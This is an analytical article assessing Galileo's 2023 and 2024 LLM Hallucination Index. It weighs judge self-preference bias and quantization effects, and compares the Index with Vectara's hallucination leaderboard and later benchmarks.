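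γ measures self-preference and λ measures preference for the family, both after allowing for quality as people saw it. γ was positive for the GPT models, and GPT judges also scored their siblings too highly. Spiliopoulou and colleagues put the effect at roughly 0.02, on a scale where most scores fell between 0.90 and 1. Self-preference in GPT models was stronger for factual correctness than for most other qualities, and most models showed more of it on open-ended questions than on summaries. This suggests that the Index's two Correctness tasks are more exposed than its task with documents. In a smaller analysis of older data, GPT-4 favoured its family when it graded answers that included some from GPT-3.5-turbo-0613, one of the models in the Index.

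ChainPoll asks for yes-or-no verdicts, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested verdicts of this kind. On a set of medical conversations, it compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five judges from different families. GPT-5 favored itself by nearly 5 points out of 100, and Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, had the largest bias toward itself, at almost 11 points. But judges did not always favor models from the same maker. GPT-5 marked GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, down by 1.5 points, and the Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or their family.

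Two other studies found larger family effects when judges compared answers directly. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open families chose between pairs of answers, none of which were their own. Answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the others. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this cut the measured effect by 61%. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranking eight answers to medical questions placed those from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. These results probably overstate the risk for the Index, because Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in head-to-head comparisons than in yes-or-no verdicts.

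A reasonable estimate is therefore that the Index favours OpenAI's models by 0.02 to 0.05, with 0.10 as an extreme. Correcting for a bias of 0.02 would put Llama-2-70b ahead of GPT-4 on long texts, and correcting for 0.05 would erase GPT-4's lead over Zephyr on questions answered with documents. GPT-4's lead of 0.12 over Llama-2-70b on questions answered from memory would shrink but remain after any correction in that range. Its leads over MPT-7b would remain even after a correction of 0.10.

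Self-preference is a poor explanation for GPT-4's first place among OpenAI's models. If a judge favors its own answers most, gpt-3.5-turbo, the judge here, should have helped the GPT-3.5 models more than GPT-4. Self-preference also doesn't affect comparisons among the open models, such as Llama-2-70b's lead of 0.25 over MPT-7b when answering from memory.

### Compressed copies of the open models

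Galileo's 4-bit compression of the open models probably also favoured OpenAI in the ranking, though most measurements suggest a small effect. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) found that compressing models from 16 bits to 4 barely changed how well they judged simple statements as true or false, while compressing to 2 bits lowered one model's performance by up to 40%. *GHOST-Q* (2026) tested formats including NF4, which Galileo used, on models that answer questions about images. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.43 percentage points, although accuracy on particular kinds of question rose or fell by more.

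Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2024), in *The Impact of Quantization on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested three of the Index's own models with documents in the prompt. One task was to predict how many stars a person would give a product, based on that person's earlier reviews. The other was to write a title for a research paper in its author's style. They used a different 4-bit method, AWQ, and measured these changes with one to five documents:

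| Model | Star ratings | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 1% to 23% worse | 10% to 12% worse |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 8% to 9% worse | up to 1% worse |
| Zephyr-7b-beta | 1% to 3% better | 2% worse to 1% better |

Yazan and colleagues conclude that compression does little harm to a small model that does a task well. Their tasks are very different from the Index's, and a percentage change in the error of a star rating can't be converted into a change in Context Adherence. But the results make it unlikely that compression hurt every open model equally.

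The worst published case of damage from compression is in *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), which measured how often models invent the names of software packages. The models were compressed with bitsandbytes, the same library Galileo used. On one set of programming problems, 4-bit compression raised the rate from 54% to 99% in a model with half a billion parameters. This result is a poor guide to Llama-2-70b, because the damage was most extreme in small models and even the smallest models in the Index have 14 times as many parameters as this one.

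For most of the open models, a loss of 0.01 to 0.03 from compression seems plausible, and perhaps 0.05 or a little more for a sensitive one such as Llama-2-7b. A company that plans to run a compressed model to save money may not want to correct for this loss, since it would use the compressed copy. The correction matters for judging whether OpenAI's models were better than the open models as originally released.

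The two biases add up. Suppose the judge added 0.05 to OpenAI's scores and compression took 0.05 from the open models. GPT-4's lead over MPT-7b would then be 0.27 from memory, 0.20 on long texts and 0.08 with documents, all still well beyond chance. Its lead over Llama-2-70b from memory would fall from 0.12 to 0.02, a tie. Zephyr would beat GPT-4 by 0.05 with documents, and Llama-2-70b would beat it by 0.09 on long texts. The Index therefore cannot settle the order of GPT-4 and the best open models on two of its three tasks. These corrections are near the top of the plausible range, though, so they don't show that the open models were better.

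### Zephyr and the model ten times its size

With documents, Zephyr scored 0.71 and Llama-2-70b 0.68, although Zephyr has 7 billion parameters and Llama 70 billion. In its announcement, Galileo presents this as a challenge to the idea that bigger models are inherently better. Self-preference can't explain the gap, because neither model is OpenAI's. But the gap is only 1.5 standard errors on the first reading of "20k+ rows", and compression could account for it. If compression made Llama-2-70b lose about 4% more of its score than Zephyr did, the two would have been level without it. Larger models usually lose less from compression, so that is possible rather than likely.

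Zephyr's lead over Falcon-40b is stronger evidence for Galileo's point. Falcon has nearly six times as many parameters but scored 0.60, more than five standard errors below Zephyr, so a small model can be more faithful to its documents than a much larger one.

Neither comparison isolates size, however, because Zephyr, Llama and Falcon come from different makers and differ in their training data and methods. The cleanest test in the published scores is between two sizes of Llama 2. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.13 higher than the 7-billion one when answering from memory. Size probably matters more for that task because a larger model can store more facts, whereas with documents the facts are already in the prompt.

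Context Adherence also measures only whether the documents support an answer. A model can score well by copying a sentence from the passage without answering the question, so Zephyr's 0.71 doesn't show that it gave more useful answers than Llama-2-70b. A company considering Zephyr as a cheap substitute would need to check the usefulness of its answers separately.

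## How the ranking was received and what replaced it

Much of what appeared about the Index in 2023 came directly from Galileo. AIwire ran the company's announcement, and insideHPC reprinted it in December with a link to the ChainPoll paper. *Galileo LLM Hallucination Index*, a repost by the investment firm Walden Catalyst, repeats several paragraphs of Galileo's page without mentioning that the firm had invested in Galileo.

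VentureBeat and the newsletter Synthedia did some reporting of their own. VentureBeat reported most of the scores on launch day and quoted only Atindriyo Sanyal, Galileo's technology chief at the time. Synthedia interviewed Vikram Chatterji, Galileo's chief executive, who also demonstrated the company's software at Synthedia's conference. Synthedia called the Index "useful as a starting point", reasoning that a model with fewer hallucinations will probably keep its advantage after a company retrains it or rewrites its prompts. That is plausible, but Galileo did not test it.

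Neither outlet tested the method, quoted an outside researcher, or told its readers that a language model had graded the answers, although Galileo stated on the ranking page that the scores did not come from people. Synthedia described Correctness as the probability that a response is factually accurate, and Galileo used similar words. Both descriptions overstate what the score means. A score of 0.77 is an average of the grading model's verdicts, and Galileo has not shown that 77% of such answers are true.

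Practitioners seem to have said very little about the Index in public. Hacker News and Reddit threads about it are hard to find, and Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, shows no Hacker News points for the launch post by Sheth and colleagues. beam, a site that rates software projects, lists 116 stars (users' bookmarks) for the Index's GitHub repository in its profile *rungalileo/hallucination-index* and labels the repository "dying". Companies may have used the ranking without posting about it, so this is weak evidence about its influence.

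### Galileo's commercial interest

Galileo sold the two metrics that produced the ranking, so a successful Index would advertise them. It did not sell language models and had no obvious reason to favour GPT-4 or any other model. It did have an interest in persuading companies that hallucination varies a lot between models and tasks, and that ChainPoll measures it well. Galileo's claims for the metrics, such as the 87% accuracy figure, therefore deserve the most scepticism, and they are also the claims for which it published the least supporting detail.

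To its credit, Galileo had published a paper on the method before the Index came out, and the paper included the mediocre result on long texts. That gave outsiders something to criticise, even without the judge's prompt. Galileo's Sanyal also warned readers not to treat the results "as gospel", though in the same sentence he called the Index "an extremely thorough starting point". The warning is fair, but it is too general to tell readers which results are weak.

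### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a company's documents, ranked many of the same models in the same month. Its *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* gives results as of 1 November 2023. Vectara gave each model about 1,000 documents, mostly news articles, and asked for summaries that used only what the documents contained. A small model (184 million parameters) that Vectara had trained only for this task then classified each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its document. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries classified as inconsistent.

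Some models refused to summarise articles that contained words their content filters blocked. Vectara therefore counted only the 831 documents that every model had summarised, as Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* explains. The two rankings have six models in common, if the versions of GPT-3.5 count as one:

| Model | Vectara: hallucination rate | Index: from memory | Index: with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
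| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.74 to 0.75 |
| Llama-2-70b | 5.1% | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-7b | 5.6% | 0.52 | – |
| Llama-2-13b | 5.9% | 0.59 | – |
| Mistral-7b | 9.4% | 0.59 | – |

Vectara's summarisation test is most like the Index's task with documents, and the three models with published scores on that task come in the same order in both. All six models have from-memory scores in the Index. Of their 15 pairs, 12 have the same order in the from-memory and Vectara rankings, two have the opposite order and one is a tie in the Index. Both reversals involve Llama-2-7b, which came last of the six from memory but fourth in Vectara's test. Those two results are compatible, because a model doesn't need to recall facts to summarise an article.

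The top models in Vectara's ranking were as close together as those in Galileo's. Their rates imply about 25 bad summaries for GPT-4 and about 29 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's lead over Llama-2-70b was 2.1 percentage points, or about 2.2 standard errors, so it was probably not due to chance.

The agreement is useful because Vectara's detector was not an OpenAI model, and Vectara ran the Llama models through a commercial hosting service instead of using Galileo's compressed copies. OpenAI's models still came first, so it is less likely that their lead over Llama-2-70b when models were given documents came entirely from Galileo's judge and compression. Vectara also tested rivals that Galileo had left out. Anthropic's Claude 2 had a hallucination rate of 8.5%, and Google's two PaLM models had rates of 12.1% and 27.2%. GPT-4 would probably still have ranked first with documents if the Index had included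 these models.

But Vectara's detector also had serious faults. Vectara reported that it did better overall than four other detectors on tests from research that predated ChatGPT. Tamber and colleagues later tested the same version on the RAGTruth summaries, which came from newer models. Its balanced accuracy was 53%, barely above guessing, and 66% when they split each summary into separate claims. Agreement between two unreliable detectors is better evidence than the result of one if they make different mistakes, but it isn't conclusive.

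Vectara graded only summaries because, it argued, a judge without a source text would have to supply the answers itself, and so would need to be about as large as the models it grades, or larger. Galileo's Correctness metric grades answers without a source text in two of the Index's three tasks, with gpt-3.5-turbo grading GPT-4. The 0.99 that the judge gave to "Mozart" is the kind of error we would expect from Vectara's argument. The argument goes a little too far, since recognising a wrong answer can be easier than producing the right one, and ChainPoll did sort TriviaQA answers fairly well. But a judge without a source document still has to rely on its own memory, which can be wrong.

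### Citations by researchers

Vectara released its detector, its source documents and the models' summaries, so other people could build on them. Bao and colleagues took the material for FaithBench from Vectara's leaderboard. *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of hallucination tests, adopts the leaderboard as its test of summarising, partly because Vectara keeps updating it. By May 2025 the leaderboard covered more than 130 models, according to Tamber and colleagues.

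Bao and colleagues mention Galileo's Index mainly as an example of a leaderboard with an automatic judge. They object that such rankings, including Galileo's and Vectara's, depend on detectors with accuracy below 80% on standard tests. They also complain that existing benchmarks cover too few families of models, many of them outdated. Both complaints fit the 2023 Index well, although the researchers compare their own results with its second edition. Their connection with Vectara makes them competitors of Galileo, but they apply the criticism of detectors to Vectara's leaderboard too.

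Tamber and colleagues point out that the Index relies on a single judge, whereas Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark combines judgments from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Using a mixed panel is a sensible precaution against bias towards models from a judge's own family. Tamber and colleagues date the Index to 2023 but name GPT-4o as the judge, although it was the judge only in the second edition.

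### The second edition

Galileo had planned to update the Index every quarter, but in May 2024 the repository still showed the rankings of 15 November 2023. The second edition came out on 29 July 2024, more than eight months after the first. Galileo's *Methodology* for that edition gives the schedule for updates as "every two quarters".

All 22 models in the new edition were different versions from those in the first, although the announcement in AIwire said Galileo had added 11 models to the original 11. The announcement also named GPT-4o as one of "last year's winners", but OpenAI released it six months after the first Index. The new list had 12 open and 10 proprietary models, and the proprietary ones now came from Anthropic, Google, Cohere and Mistral as well as OpenAI.

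Galileo dropped the two tasks that gave models no documents and tested only answers from supplied text, using short, medium and long prompts. Language models read text as word fragments called tokens, with roughly four tokens for every three English words. Short prompts had fewer than 5,000 tokens, medium ones 5,000 to 25,000, and long ones 40,000 to 100,000.

For the short prompts, Galileo kept DROP, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, and replaced NarrativeQA with ConvFinQA, which involves calculations in a conversation about company finances. GPT-4o judged the answers, again with ChainPoll. SiliconANGLE's *Midrange and open-source large language models earn top marks* (2024) explained that a second language model had graded the answers, which the 2023 press coverage had not done.

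For the medium and long tests, Galileo cut recent company filings into chunks, chose one chunk as the "needle", and wrote a question whose answer appeared only in that chunk. One question was what percentage of its employees Nvidia lost in its 2024 fiscal year (the answer was 2.7%). Galileo then moved the needle through 20 positions in the text and checked whether each response contained the answer. In a 10,000-token prompt, the positions were 500 tokens apart.

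This test measures whether a model can find a fact, which covers only part of hallucination. A model fails if it overlooks the needle and reports that the documents lack the answer, even though it has made up no figure, but it could pass if it gives the right figure and adds an invented explanation.

| Model | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
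| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2-72b-instruct (Alibaba, open) | 0.95 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

Galileo named Claude 3.5 Sonnet the best model. Its three scores were the same as those of Claude 3 Opus, which cost five times as much, and it beat GPT-4o only on short prompts, by 0.01. GPT-4's lead on two tasks in 2023 had been just as small, and Galileo again published no margins of error.

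The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because the medium test had only 100 prompts (20 positions at each of five lengths). A model that fails 3% of the time would answer all 100 correctly about once in 20 attempts, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The true chance is probably higher, because this calculation treats the prompts as independent, while Galileo kept the question the same and changed only where the answer was.

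FaithBench's human annotations offer a partial check on Galileo's ranking. The annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 40% of GPT-4o's summaries and 48% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With 75 summaries each, that gap could be due to chance. When Bao and colleagues also counted additions that were true but absent from the article, Claude fell to seventh of ten models. Context Adherence is also supposed to penalise such additions. However, FaithBench contains only difficult summaries, so its ranking can differ from Galileo's without either being wrong.

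#### What Galileo fixed

The second edition dealt with several faults of the first. It compared OpenAI with its main commercial rivals, used a stronger judge and left out the noisy NarrativeQA questions. Galileo generated the answers through the model makers' services, the hosting company Together and Hugging Face, and its methodology no longer mentions 4-bit compression. Galileo also published each model's score on each public dataset, and it used recent filings, which reduced the chance that models had already seen the material in training.

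The judge model still came from OpenAI, but an Anthropic model won, so any bias toward OpenAI's models was too small to decide first place. Galileo still gave little detail about human validation, citing an "85% correlation with human feedback" without describing the comparison. Correlation is also a different measure from the 87% accuracy it had claimed before. The new edition did not measure how often models state falsehoods from memory.

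#### Scores from the two editions

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.74 or 0.75 with documents in 2023, depending on the version, and 0.84 on short prompts in 2024. The difference is not reliable evidence that the model improved, because Galileo had changed the model version, the judge and one of the datasets, and each change could have moved the score. To measure progress, Galileo would have had to run some of the old models through the new test, which it did not do.

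*Models Ranked for Hallucinations* concludes from the higher scores in 2024 than in 2023 that model builders have reduced hallucinations. They may have, but these scores are poor evidence for it. The article also calls it curious that models did better with medium prompts than with short ones, and suggests giving models more text than they seem to need. More likely, the medium test was easier, because it required models to find one stated fact, while DROP and ConvFinQA required them to calculate.

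### From hallucinations to agents

Galileo does not appear to have published a third edition. It did revise the second in place, since Galileo's *A Ranking & Evaluation Framework For LLM Hallucinations* later compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with OpenAI's o1, which came out after July 2024. By then, GPT-4o-mini had replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash as the best value for money.

Galileo moved on to ranking agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. eDiscovery Today's *Which AI agent is the best?* (2025) reported in February that Galileo had launched an Agent Leaderboard with 17 models. *Launching Agent Leaderboard v2* (Bhavsar, 2025) announced a harder version in July, with long conversations set in five industries and a score for whether the agent completed what the user asked. Vectara continued its hallucination leaderboard but replaced the original documents with a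 larger, more difficult set for models such as GPT-5.

Cisco announced on 9 April 2026 that it was buying Galileo. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco buys Galileo to strengthen Splunk's agentic monitoring capabilities* (2026) reports that Cisco wanted the software for Splunk, its platform for monitoring computer systems, and did not disclose the price. Cisco has since completed the purchase, according to Splunk, and Galileo's product is now called Splunk Agent Observability.
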